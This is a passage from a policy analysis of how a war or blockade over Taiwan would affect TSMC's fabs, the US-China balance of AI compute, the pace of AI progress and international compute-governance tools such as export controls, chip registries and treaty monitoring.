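TSMC's suppliers currently follow American rules because they would rather lose Chinese business than anger Washington. Collins and Erickson, who call a complete cut-off an "economic murder-suicide pact", fear that this would change if the United States had just failed to keep the routes to Taiwan open. Washington's threats would carry less weight, and complying would mean ASML losing TSMC, its largest customer for EUV machines.

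Beijing could make cooperation more attractive by continuing to sell chips, even to American companies. It could then add conditions, such as requiring buyers to accept its control of Taiwan or share their designs, and give Chinese firms first claim on the best processors. Collins and Erickson also expect Beijing to stop TSMC's investment in Arizona and to push new fabs towards the mainland.

This is a serious argument, but it holds only if every critical supplier keeps cooperating. Congress could ban the tools that make TSMC's chips even if American companies still wanted the chips. Washington already treats a Chinese parent company as grounds for refusing chips to a designer, so applying the same reasoning to a Chinese-owned foundry would be a small legal step. Governments could also impose a partial embargo, allowing spare parts for existing lines but refusing machines for new ones. That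 would keep chips flowing for a time while TSMC fell behind.

The staff might also work poorly for new owners. Collins and Erickson note that it is harder to compel people to do a difficult job well than to deter them from acting. Many of TSMC's executives are American citizens or have American children, and Hong Kong's fate has made Beijing's promises of autonomy unpopular across Taiwanese politics. In the earlier yield example, a fall in the success rate of each step from 99.99% to 99.9% cut the share of working chips from 90% to 37%. Tired or resentful staff could do that much damage without sabotage. Collins and Erickson suggest giving employees a stake in resisting a takeover by granting them shares that become void if a Chinese buyer gains control.

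Still, most people in occupied countries keep working, because they have families to support. Czech workers at Škoda built weapons for Germany throughout the war. TSMC's engineers would have few other jobs to go to if the borders were closed, and Beijing would have good reason to treat them well at first.

Some Chinese commentators have already proposed guarantees for TSMC after unification. According to the yam News commentary, Hupan Kanju, a Beijing social media account that covers Taiwan, proposed that TSMC would keep its management autonomy and property rights, gain closer access to the mainland market and share its prosperity with smaller firms and ordinary households. The account is not a government office, and its proposal does not bind Beijing. The proposal also does not cover where TSMC would get EUV parts.

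### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What it requires | When it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | Fighting or deliberate demolition ruins the clean rooms and machines | During an invasion |
| Idle | The plants survive, but power, staff or an essential supplier is missing | In the first year after an invasion |
| Running at older nodes | Steady power, enough technicians, and parts and chemicals from China or smugglers | Some years after a conquest, or after suppliers abandon a Chinese-owned TSMC |
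| Running fully | All of TSMC's present suppliers, willing engineers and customers | After a settlement that the United States and its allies tolerate |

An invasion would probably lead to one of the first two outcomes. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told *60 Minutes* that war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to yam News. Fabs that survived would stand idle at first, because the fighting would cut power and supplies even if nobody set out to stop production. Engineers would then need months to clean the plants, recalibrate the machines and restore the previous yields.

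Liu and Chen pass too quickly over the possibility of production at older nodes. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV machines, and SMIC makes 7 nm chips without them today. With enough time, Chinese engineers could probably restart some of TSMC's older lines, using mainland suppliers where they exist. This would give Beijing more capacity but no process more advanced than SMIC's.

China could plausibly run the fabs at full operation only if the takeover were peaceful enough to keep both the staff and the foreign suppliers. Even then, a Chinese-owned TSMC could begin at full output, lose ASML's service a year later and fall back to older nodes. The fabs could also recover if embargoes weakened and parts started arriving again.

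If the leading-edge fabs were lost or stood idle, replacing them elsewhere would take at least two to three years even under an emergency programme. Collins and Erickson consider five years more realistic, because the new plants would also need suppliers and a skilled workforce.

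## Who would lead in AI compute after a cut-off?

If Taiwan's fabs stopped for years, hardly anyone would get new AI chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. Most of those chips belong to American companies, so three years after a cut-off the United States would probably still have several times as much AI compute as China, though its lead would have narrowed. China could catch up by 2030 only if almost all of America's new supply disappeared and Chinese chipmakers expanded as fast as optimists expect.

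### Installed stock and new supply

A simple model separates the installed stock, meaning the AI chips already in data centres, from the new supply that arrives each year. For either side,

*S*(*t*+1) = (1 − *d*)*S*(*t*) + (1 − *f*)*P*(*t*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the stock at the start of year *t*, *d* is the share of chips that owners retire each year, *P*(*t*) is the planned new supply and *f* is the share of that supply lost in the cut-off.

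To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the United States and its partners have 100 units of AI compute and expect to add 100 a year, 90 of which pass through Taiwan. China has 10 units and adds 5 home-made units a year. Neither side retires any chips.

| | US and partners | China | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| After one year | 110 | 15 | 7.3 to 1 |
| After two years | 120 | 20 | 6 to 1 |
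| After three years | 130 | 25 | 5.2 to 1 |

Without the cut-off, the American side would have reached 400. It loses far more than China does and is still well ahead.

Over a longer period the lead keeps shrinking towards 2 to 1, because the original stock becomes a smaller share of each side's total and the ratio approaches that of what they can still add (10 units a year against 5). China would eventually overtake only if more than 95 of the 100 yearly units came through Taiwan. Even if all 100 did, China would need 18 years of adding 5 units a year to draw level. A cut-off therefore helps China only slowly unless China's own output grows quickly.

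### The numbers for 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of one H100, an accelerator that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total in January at more than 15 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes about 5 million to Google, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The higher figure seems the better estimate for the end of 2025.

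Epoch expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million H100e in 2026. Google's chips should add several million, since Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter alone. AMD and Amazon add more, so world output for the year is probably about 30 million. Growth rates give the same estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, about 12 million of a stock of 20 million would date from 2025, and 2.5 times 12 million is 30 million. The world would then end 2026 with about 50 million H100e, more than half of it less than a year old.

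According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. That gives 36 million H100e for the United States and 5 million for China, a lead of about 7 to 1. An earlier dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the shares at 75% and 15%, a lead of 5 to 1, but it covered individual large machines rather than all chips.

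The 5 million figure probably overstates China's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Huawei's entire production in 2026 adds only 880,000, less than the capacity of a single American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

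China's future output is harder to estimate, mainly because of memory. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them with Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest rely on smuggled HBM and a stockpile of foreign HBM that should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, assuming Chinese memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete for the same memory.

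The calculation below uses these inputs, in millions of H100e, for a cut-off at the start of 2027:

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 36 | 5 |
| Planned supply in 2027, 2028 and 2029 | 44, 88, 176 | Central ramp: 1, 1.5, 4 |
| | | Fast ramp: 2, 6, 15 |
| Chips retired each year | 10% | 10% |

The American figures assume that supply doubles each year, slightly slower than its growth since 2024. Epoch's forecast for Nvidia, nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, implies about the same rate. In the fast ramp, China reaches Epoch's optimistic level for 2030 a year early. China gets no foreign chips after the cut-off in either case.

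The retirement rate is a guess. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, which suggests 17–20% a year, but most of the stock is very new and owners would run old chips for longer in a shortage.

### How much would the lead shrink?

| Share of planned US supply lost | US stock at the end of 2029 | US lead, central ramp | US lead, fast ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99 million | 10.1 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
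| 90% | 55 million | 5.6 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 100% in 2027, 96% in 2028, 90% in 2029 | 47 million | 4.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 95% | 41 million | 4.2 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 26 million | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

China would end 2029 with about 10 million H100e if its output grows at the central rate, or about 26 million at the fast rate. It would draw level with the United States by then only if its output grows at the fast rate and the United States gets no new chips for three years. At the central rate, China would need another year. If it made 15 million H100e in 2030 and the United States still made none, both would end that year with about 24 million.

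The row with a falling loss is the most realistic. It roughly follows the earlier estimate of the share of leading-edge wafers that TSMC could both make and package outside Taiwan, which was 4% at the end of 2028 and 15% at the end of 2030. It may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the overseas fabs open on schedule without help from Taiwan.

It may also be too pessimistic, because that estimate covers every kind of leading-edge chip and a government could give accelerators priority. If it made nothing else, TSMC's first Arizona fab could make over 3 million two-die accelerators a year, at its originally planned size and the yield assumed earlier. If each matched three H100s, that would be 10 million H100e, nearly a quarter of what the United States would expect to receive in 2027. But packaging is a tighter limit than wafers, so it affects *f* more in the first two years.

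These ratios measure arithmetic capacity, which matters most for training. Running a finished model for users often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch expects Huawei's 2028 output to equal 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, compared with about 1 million in arithmetic capacity. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

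Export policy could shift the balance of AI compute about as much as a cut-off could. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares America's installed compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Assuming no war, its projections for the American lead in 2030 range from 3 to 1, if Washington lets China rent American compute and Chinese chip production expands successfully, to 17 to 1, if Washington enforces strict controls and Chinese production falls short.

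The date of the cut-off also matters, because on the planned schedule the American stock would more than double during 2027, from 36 million to 76 million H100e. If Beijing wanted to limit American compute, each year of delay would roughly double the stock that a cut-off could not affect.

### Why analysts disagree

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if China invaded Taiwan, AI development in the West would suffer far more than in China, and that China could even overtake the United States and become the world's single dominant power. It points out that the West relies on one island for its best chips, while China spends the equivalent of a US CHIPS Act (the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories) on its own industry every year.

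The argument against this is that China would lose foreign chips too, because Washington would stop selling accelerators to an enemy and would try much harder to stop smuggling. The United States would still have its data centres, TSMC's plants in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. China's industry might suffer less from the war, but it would start far behind.

China could lose a lot of compute in a cut-off. Smuggled chips made up about a third of its compute at the end of 2025. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the current American rule could allow exports of up to one million H200-class accelerators. Each has about the processing power of an H100, so those exports alone could match Huawei's expected output in 2028. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more compute than it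 could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies also rent compute in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI does not count in its smuggling estimate. They would lose that access on the first day of a war. In the model, this would reduce China's stock of compute as well as its supply. The calculation above omits this loss, so it slightly understates the American lead.

Epoch has also estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through each economy industry by industry and modelled a shock from Taiwan. The estimate is good evidence that China would suffer badly, but it is weak evidence about who would lead in AI because it covers all chips, including those in Chinese phones and cars.

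Both sides can accept the figures above and still disagree, because Hendrycks and colleagues mostly compare new supply, while their critics mostly compare the chips each country already has. If nothing replaced Taiwan's output for ten years, most of today's accelerators would be gone and Chinese production would determine who leads. Over three years, the existing American chips would matter more than anything SMIC and Huawei could add.

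The period that matters depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Rhodium Group describes a dispute in Washington over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic and many of those who favour strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of the opposing view that self-improvement is one more step in AI's normal development.

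If Anthropic is right, chips installed before a cut-off could decide the race before Chinese fabs caught up. A cut-off would then help China less than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, even though they also expect AI to bring decisive advantages. Their argument is strongest if AI takes a decade or more to bring those advantages.

The two sides also make different assumptions about how well Chinese chipmaking would survive the war. Chinese fabs still buy equipment, parts and chemicals from Japan and Europe, so a broad embargo would slow their production. American forces could also attack the fabs, though that would invite attacks on American ones. If Chinese output were half the central figures, China would have under 7 million H100e at the end of 2029. The United States would have 47 million, a lead of 7 to 1, which is almost exactly what it is now.

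None of this holds if the cut-off ends in a settlement that leaves TSMC running and gives Beijing a share of its chips. If China received just 10% of the 60 million H100e the world would expect to add in 2027, it would gain 6 million, which is more than its whole present stock and nearly as much as it would make in three years on the central ramp. If Washington considered only the lost American supply, it might accept such a deal to restart the fabs, and so give away much of its lead.

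RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concluded that whoever can best withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips has the upper hand. RAND had run an exercise with American officials and companies, who found no good short-term response. The exercise predates the recent growth in AI data centres. The stock of installed AI chips now gives the United States some of that resilience in AI, though not in cars, phones or weapons.

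### How long would AI progress be delayed?

Forecasts made before the current round of building varied widely. One estimate was that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another, from 2022, was that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona and AI companies have installed most of the compute they own.

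Recent work still suggests that recovery would take years. CNAS (2026) found in May that chipmakers need years to add capacity and have none to spare in the present shortage. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, reports that current projects should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030. Even then, the country would have only about 10% of world output across all types of chip.

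Rebuilding in the middle of a war with China could take longer. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) states that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths they need. Even a 5% share matters because, as with gallium, losing a cheap input can stop production.

The stock model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the United States loses all its new supply in 2027, 96% in 2028, 90% in 2029 and 85% in 2030, and that planned supply would have kept doubling. Without the cut-off, it would have had 76 million H100e at the end of 2027. It would instead reach that level in the second half of 2030, two and a half to three years late. Delays to the overseas fabs would push the date back further.

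AI progress could continue even if the stock of chips stopped growing, because companies can choose how to use the chips they have. As an illustration, a developer might use 5% of its compute for its largest training run and the rest for smaller experiments and paying customers. It could then make the next run ten times larger without buying more chips, but it would have to serve far fewer customers.

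A government could go further and combine the chips of several companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected in 2025 that the leading machine of 2030 would perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> such operations a second, so the machine would equal about 20 million H100e. The United States will have almost twice that at the end of 2026, but in data centres spread across the country and owned by competing companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a deal with these five companies would cover most of it. Connecting distant sites well enough to train one model would be a hard engineering problem.

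### Could better algorithms replace the missing chips?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. Three years at that rate is four and a half halvings, so the same chips could do the work of about 23 times as many.

Multiplying the stock in the model by the gain from algorithms gives "effective compute", whose growth can be counted in doublings. On the planned schedule, the American stock would grow almost ninefold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, or 3.1 doublings. Algorithms would add 4.5 doublings, for a total of 7.6. In the realistic cut-off case, the stock would grow only from 36 million to 47 million, or 0.4 doublings, and the same gain from algorithms would bring the total to 4.9. By this measure, AI would still advance at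 almost two thirds of the planned pace.

That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They test ideas by training models, and some methods are useful only in large ones. If algorithmic progress ran at half its former speed after a cut-off, the total would be 2.6 doublings, about a third of the planned pace. A shortage would also lead some researchers to put more effort into efficiency than they do now.

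Companies could reduce the compute needed to run models sooner than the compute needed to train them. Epoch notes that the choice of software for running a model can change its performance more than tenfold on the same hardware. Companies that could not buy more machines would have a strong reason to look for such gains, and could use the freed compute for research.

Better algorithms would help the United States recover from a cut-off, but they might not preserve its lead. If researchers published a method that halved the compute needed, the United States and China would benefit equally, and the ratio of their effective compute would stay the same. Chinese developers have also had more practice working with scarce compute. Epoch expects the shortage to push them to tune their models closely to Huawei's chips, which would improve Huawei's software. American companies could keep their best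 methods secret, although rivals have often found their own versions of new techniques within months.

If AI systems could do research themselves, idle accelerators could be used to run more of them, and the country with more chips could find new algorithms faster. Its installed stock would then give it a lasting advantage that published papers would not cancel out. Rhodium Group says fully autonomous self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near.

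### Would a slower race be a safer one?

More time would help anyone trying to make AI safe. Researchers could study existing models before developers trained much larger ones, and governments could write rules for systems that did not become outdated within months. Some AI companies already want a slower pace. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic thinks the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. A cut-off would slow American developers without anyone having to trust anyone else, and it would also end China's supply of foreign chips.

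But China's stock would keep growing relative to America's. On the central ramp it would nearly double by the end of 2029, while the American stock grew by about a third. A developer with a large lead can give up some of it to be more cautious, and a narrower lead leaves less room to do so. Safety work also uses chips, which a shortage would make more expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that testing models and improving safeguards take compute that could otherwise speed up development, and that competition between states can push such work aside.

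War would do more damage than the chip shortage. Washington and Beijing would probably treat AI as a weapon, make the leading projects secret and stop discussing common limits. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to consider sabotaging a rival's AI projects if they fear that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Fear of retaliation might hold them back in peacetime, but attacking a data centre would be a much smaller step once the two countries were at war.

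Another worry is a sudden jump when the chips return, since developers would have years of unused ideas to apply to them. The model gives only limited support for this. In the realistic case the American stock doubles in 2030, from 47 million to 95 million H100e, but it would have doubled every year without the cut-off too. New fabs also take time to reach full output, so developers would know in advance that more chips were coming. A settlement that restarted intact fabs in Taiwan within weeks would be more dangerous here, because supply could recover before the two sides had agreed what to do with it.

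A slowdown could make AI safer if governments and companies used the time well, and they would be more likely to do so if they had agreed to it. A forced cut-off would also give them time, but it would destroy much of the trust they would need to use it well. Neither side would know in advance when the delay would end, so each would have a reason to start preparing for the next race immediately.

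## What happens to compute governance if allies lose the fabs?

Governments that wanted to slow AI by agreement would need rules they could enforce. Most proposals for such rules regulate chips and assume that the allies control the fabs. If the allies lost TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, controls on new chips would weaken, but controls on chips already in data centres would mostly keep working. Compute governance would probably suffer more if the fabs kept running under Beijing than if they were destroyed, because Beijing could sell their chips to anyone who rejected the rules.

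### Where the assumption of allied control enters

Sastry and colleagues list the concentrated supply chain as one reason compute can be governed, but concede that it "could change over time, potentially affecting governability". They do not mention a war over Taiwan there, and then cite American controls on chipmaking equipment as evidence that governance is possible today.

Belfield (2024) takes a more confident view in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes four institutions: national rules for the largest training runs, an international AI agency, a Secure Chips Agreement and a joint AI project led by the United States. The agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members of the agreement would sell advanced chips in quantity only to countries that met the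 agency's safety standards. Belfield says the companies that control the supply chain are in a handful of countries, "all of them allies", and he includes Taiwan. He writes that this concentration "seems unlikely to change for the foreseeable future", because the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. That is a good reason to doubt that competitors will catch up soon, but it has no bearing on a blockade or an invasion, which his argument leaves out.

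Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that "the concentration dependency" weakens them all, because they rely on a concentrated chip supply. Ansari writes that a regime that ignores the possible loss of this concentration "is building on a foundation it cannot control". Ansari is concerned about China's own chip industry and does not consider a war over Taiwan.

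In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists "geopolitical changes" among the ways governments could lose the ability to halt advanced AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to have that ability. He classes such changes as difficult to reverse and says they make it more harmful to lose track of chips, whether old or newly made.

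Governments would need to prepare differently for a slow loss of concentration in chip production than for a sudden one. If Chinese fabs gradually caught up, governments would have years to adjust their rules and would eventually face several producers. A war could, within weeks, leave them with almost no producers, or with one that Beijing controlled.

### Five tools and where they take hold

Export controls apply when a fab or seller ships a chip, or when a toolmaker ships chipmaking equipment. Governments already use them, and they don't require the buyer's cooperation. Their main weakness is that they end with the sale, so governments can lose track of a chip that a licensed buyer passes on.

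A registry is meant to close that gap by recording every change of owner, from fabrication and packaging, where the manufacturer gives each chip an identity, until someone scraps the chip. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough for a first version. Auditors would then visit data centres and compare a sample of the chips with the records. If 1% of the registered chips in a large data centre were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99 to the power of 300, or roughly 5%.

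Customer checks apply at the last step, in the data centre. Before renting out a large amount of compute, a cloud provider verifies who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the compute for, much as a bank does before opening an account. The provider can also cut the customer off later. But a determined customer could evade the checks by splitting a job among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. The checks also don't cover companies that train on their own chips.

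Hardware-enabled mechanisms are designed with the chip, built into it during fabrication and packaging, and used in the data centre. The simplest ones check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer returns after two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

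More ambitious mechanisms would count a chip's operations or stop it when a licence expires. In one design, thousands of tiny security blocks each guard some essential part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would add up to only 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the function. If work started in early 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

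Treaty monitoring of fabs starts earliest, when wafers enter the production line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach the training limit. To enforce these rules, inspectors would have to know how many accelerators leave the factories.

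Inspectors could not work out the number of good dies from wafer counts alone, because only the manufacturer knows the yield. The fab in the earlier example processes 30,000 wafers a month, with 65 large dies on each. If its managers reported a yield of 40% when the true figure was 45%, they could hide 97,500 good dies a month, or almost 600,000 two-die accelerators a year. Inspectors could catch this by also counting high-bandwidth memory, since each hidden accelerator would need several stacks of it. This is a practical reason for the draft treaty to start its monitoring with memory as well as processor dies.

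### The tools in five situations

The table rates what each tool could do if governments tried to use it. "Fabs destroyed" also covers fabs that survive but stand idle, which would have the same effect on the supply.

| Tool | Today | Fabs spread among allies | Blockade | Fabs destroyed | Fabs running under Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Strong, though disguised buyers get through | Strong if every host country enforces them | Few new chips to control; still strong on tools | Few new chips to control; still strong on tools | Fail for chips; strong on tools if suppliers hold firm |
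| Registry at manufacture | Feasible with some engineering | Feasible, with more sites to cover | Easier for existing chips | Easier for existing chips | Misses new chips unless Beijing reports them |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Partial | Partial | Partial, but more valuable | Partial, but more valuable | Weaker, because rival clouds can grow |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Only simple software functions are ready | Strong in the 2030s, if work starts soon | Only functions that an update can add | The same, until new fabs open | Missing from new chips, or in Beijing's hands |
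| Monitoring of fabs under a treaty | Feasible, but needs a treaty | Feasible, with more governments to persuade | Inspectors shut out; satellites still useful | Easy: watch for rebuilding | Possible only if Beijing agrees |

Spreading the fabs among allies would stop the regime from losing almost everything at once, but it would also increase the number of governments that have to enforce the rules. If three countries control successive steps in making a chip, any one of them can stop production, whereas if they host competing fabs, each can supply a buyer the others refuse. Suppose each country has an independent 90% chance of enforcing the rules. With successive steps, the chance that at least one does so is 99.9%, but with competing fabs, the chance that all three do is 73%. Real allies would influence one another, which would bring the two figures closer together. Every leading-edge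 fab would still need ASML's machines, so wider production would weaken the chokepoint at fabrication but not the one at equipment supply.

A halt in new supply would make existing chips easier to count. If production continued as planned, the world would add about 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, more than the total stock at the end of 2026. A six-month census would be out of date by about 30 million by the time it was finished. After a halt, the first complete count would stay roughly correct for years, and any unregistered chip found later would almost certainly have been made before the halt.

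Even if the fabs stopped producing chips, it would still be hard to count all the existing ones. Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than to find chips that companies have already sold. Smuggled chips often have no records, and governments might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Scarcity would also raise the price of old chips, giving their owners more reason to hide or resell them.

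Inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, 16 H100s could do three years from now what takes 432 today.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would lose much of its appeal if the chip supply were cut off for a long time. He expects countries to accept the rules because they want to keep buying chips, and he argues that they couldn't avoid the rules by stockpiling, since each generation of chips soon makes the last one obsolete. With the fabs shut, members would have few new chips to offer, and existing chips would stop becoming obsolete. Members could still offer rented time in data centres, most of which are American. Control over access to computing power would therefore depend more on checking data-centre customers,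 though those checks would be no more effective than they are now.

A blockade could also leave finished chips stuck in Taiwan. At the planned rate for 2027, about a million H100-equivalents would pass through the island every week, more than Huawei's expected output for all of 2026. If Beijing got hold of a few weeks' production, a registry would show which chips were missing, and the chips would eventually stop working if they needed a licence that only an authority abroad could renew. Location checks would be less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that these checks are accurate to tens to hundreds of kilometres, and the mainland is only about 130 kilometres from Taiwan at the nearest point. A chip taken from Hsinchu to Fujian might therefore appear not to have moved.

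When a blockade ends, which can happen suddenly, treaty inspectors might return to find several months of unrecorded output, especially if the fabs had kept running on priority electricity. Ansari notes that satellite images and electricity use can confirm that a fab has shut down, so outsiders could at least tell whether unrecorded output was likely.

Destroying the fabs would slow the spread of hardware-enabled mechanisms less than one might expect. If every new American accelerator had one from the start of 2029, which is an optimistic assumption, the earlier model implies that such chips would make up 55% of American compute at the end of that year without a cut-off and 37% in the realistic cut-off case. Few new chips would arrive after a cut-off, but they would join a much smaller stock. Only a complete halt in the supply of new chips would reduce the share to zero.

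### If Beijing runs the fabs

In each of the situations above, the regime's members still control most of the world's good chips. They would lose that control if TSMC produced at full rate under Beijing. China could supply its own developers first and then sell to countries that the regime excluded. Belfield says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large chip importers, might resent limits on what they could buy. Under allied control they would have to accept the limits or do without the best chips, but a Chinese-run TSMC would give them another supplier.

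Even small sales could defeat a universal limit. If 1% of the planned supply for 2027, or 600,000 H100-equivalents, went to one buyer outside the rules, those chips would perform about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. That is roughly 2,000 times the limit in the draft treaty. A leak of that size would hardly matter to a policy that only aims to keep a rival behind. Today's controls have not prevented leaks on this scale, since smugglers had brought a similar amount of compute into China by the end of 2025.

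Hardware-enabled mechanisms would fare especially badly, because they depend on trust in the manufacturer. A Chinese-run fab could leave them out of the chips it sold, or include them with a hidden flaw. Ansari divides possible attackers into companies, well-funded groups and states, and regards tampering during production as the most serious threat from a state. Opening up chips one at a time would be too slow even for an intelligence agency, while one change at the fab would affect an entire production run. Beijing could also require licences that only it could renew. The mechanisms would then work as designed but enforce Chinese conditions.

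Treaty monitoring depends less on allied control of the fabs than other forms of compute governance do, because a treaty like MIRI's needs China's consent in any case. The draft treaty has the United States and China lead the regime together on an executive council, and inspectors would visit the same fabs whoever owned them. The bargain would change, however. Washington could no longer offer access to TSMC's output, but it would still have far more installed compute than China, and Beijing would want to know what American companies were doing with it. China could open the fabs to inspectors in return for inspections of American data centres. Beijing would agree only if it cared more about limiting AI than about using its new advantage, and a government that had just gained control of TSMC might not.

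If the captured fabs could run only older processes, the damage would lie somewhere in between. Their chips would be slower and use more power, but a state could use many of them together. Nobody knows precisely how far this would get a determined developer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips as one of about 400 open research questions.

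### The repairs and what they would cost

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building fabs at home and subsidizing the extra cost. This is the only option that would replace lost chips, and American grants and tariffs already encourage it. But it is slow, and most leading-edge wafers would still come from Taiwan in 2030.

The larger drawback for compute governance is political. Washington now needs TSMC and Taipei to carry out its rules in Taiwan. A fab in Arizona is under American law, so the US government could inspect it, restrict its customers or require a function in every chip without asking anyone abroad. Enforcement would be simpler, but the regime could change as readily as American chip policy, which has shifted several times since the start of 2025. Taipei can now object to a change it thinks reckless, or at least delay it, but would lose most of that influence as production moved.

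Other countries would have more reason to distrust the system. Ansari warns that importers will resist mechanisms that give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over equipment the importers depend on. Building more fabs in Japan or Europe would spread that control among more countries, but each of them would also have to enforce the rules. As described earlier, moving production out of Taiwan could also weaken the American commitment to the island.

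Relying on the toolmakers would cost less. The Dutch government would keep its leverage over EUV machines wherever the fabs were and whoever ran them. It could even impose conditions on a Chinese-owned TSMC without retaking the fabs, by tying spare parts and service to access for inspectors.

The leverage is crude, however, because a refusal to supply parts takes time to work and does not reveal who has the chips or what they do with them. ASML would risk losing its largest customer for EUV machines, and the Netherlands would have to expect Chinese retaliation for a policy that mostly served others. Each use would also give China another reason to develop its own machines. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while lenient ones leave room for evasion. The threat would probably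 remain effective for longer if the Dutch government reserved it for an actual seizure of the fabs instead of using it in every trade dispute.

Adding functions to chips already in use could help sooner than either, since it requires no new fab. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an update to the firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could add location checks and licences to accelerators such as the H100, which already have a protected area for secure computing. An update could in principle reach the large stock of recent chips that would matter most after a cut-off.

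But an update works only if the owner installs it, and the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason not to. Ansari points out that the existing protections guard cloud customers against one another but do not protect the chip from someone who can physically attack it. The counters that already record a chip's operations are even weaker, because engineers designed them to find faults. Updates are therefore a reasonable way to supervise large American cloud companies, which have much to lose by cheating, but a poor way to supervise a hostile state.

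If American data centres needed regularly renewed licences to run, an enemy could also try to shut them down by attacking the licensing system. Some designs would require approval from several governments, which would make it harder for any one of them to abuse the system. In a war, though, approval could fail because one of those governments was cut off. A safer version would record what chips do without being able to stop them, but enforcement would be weaker.

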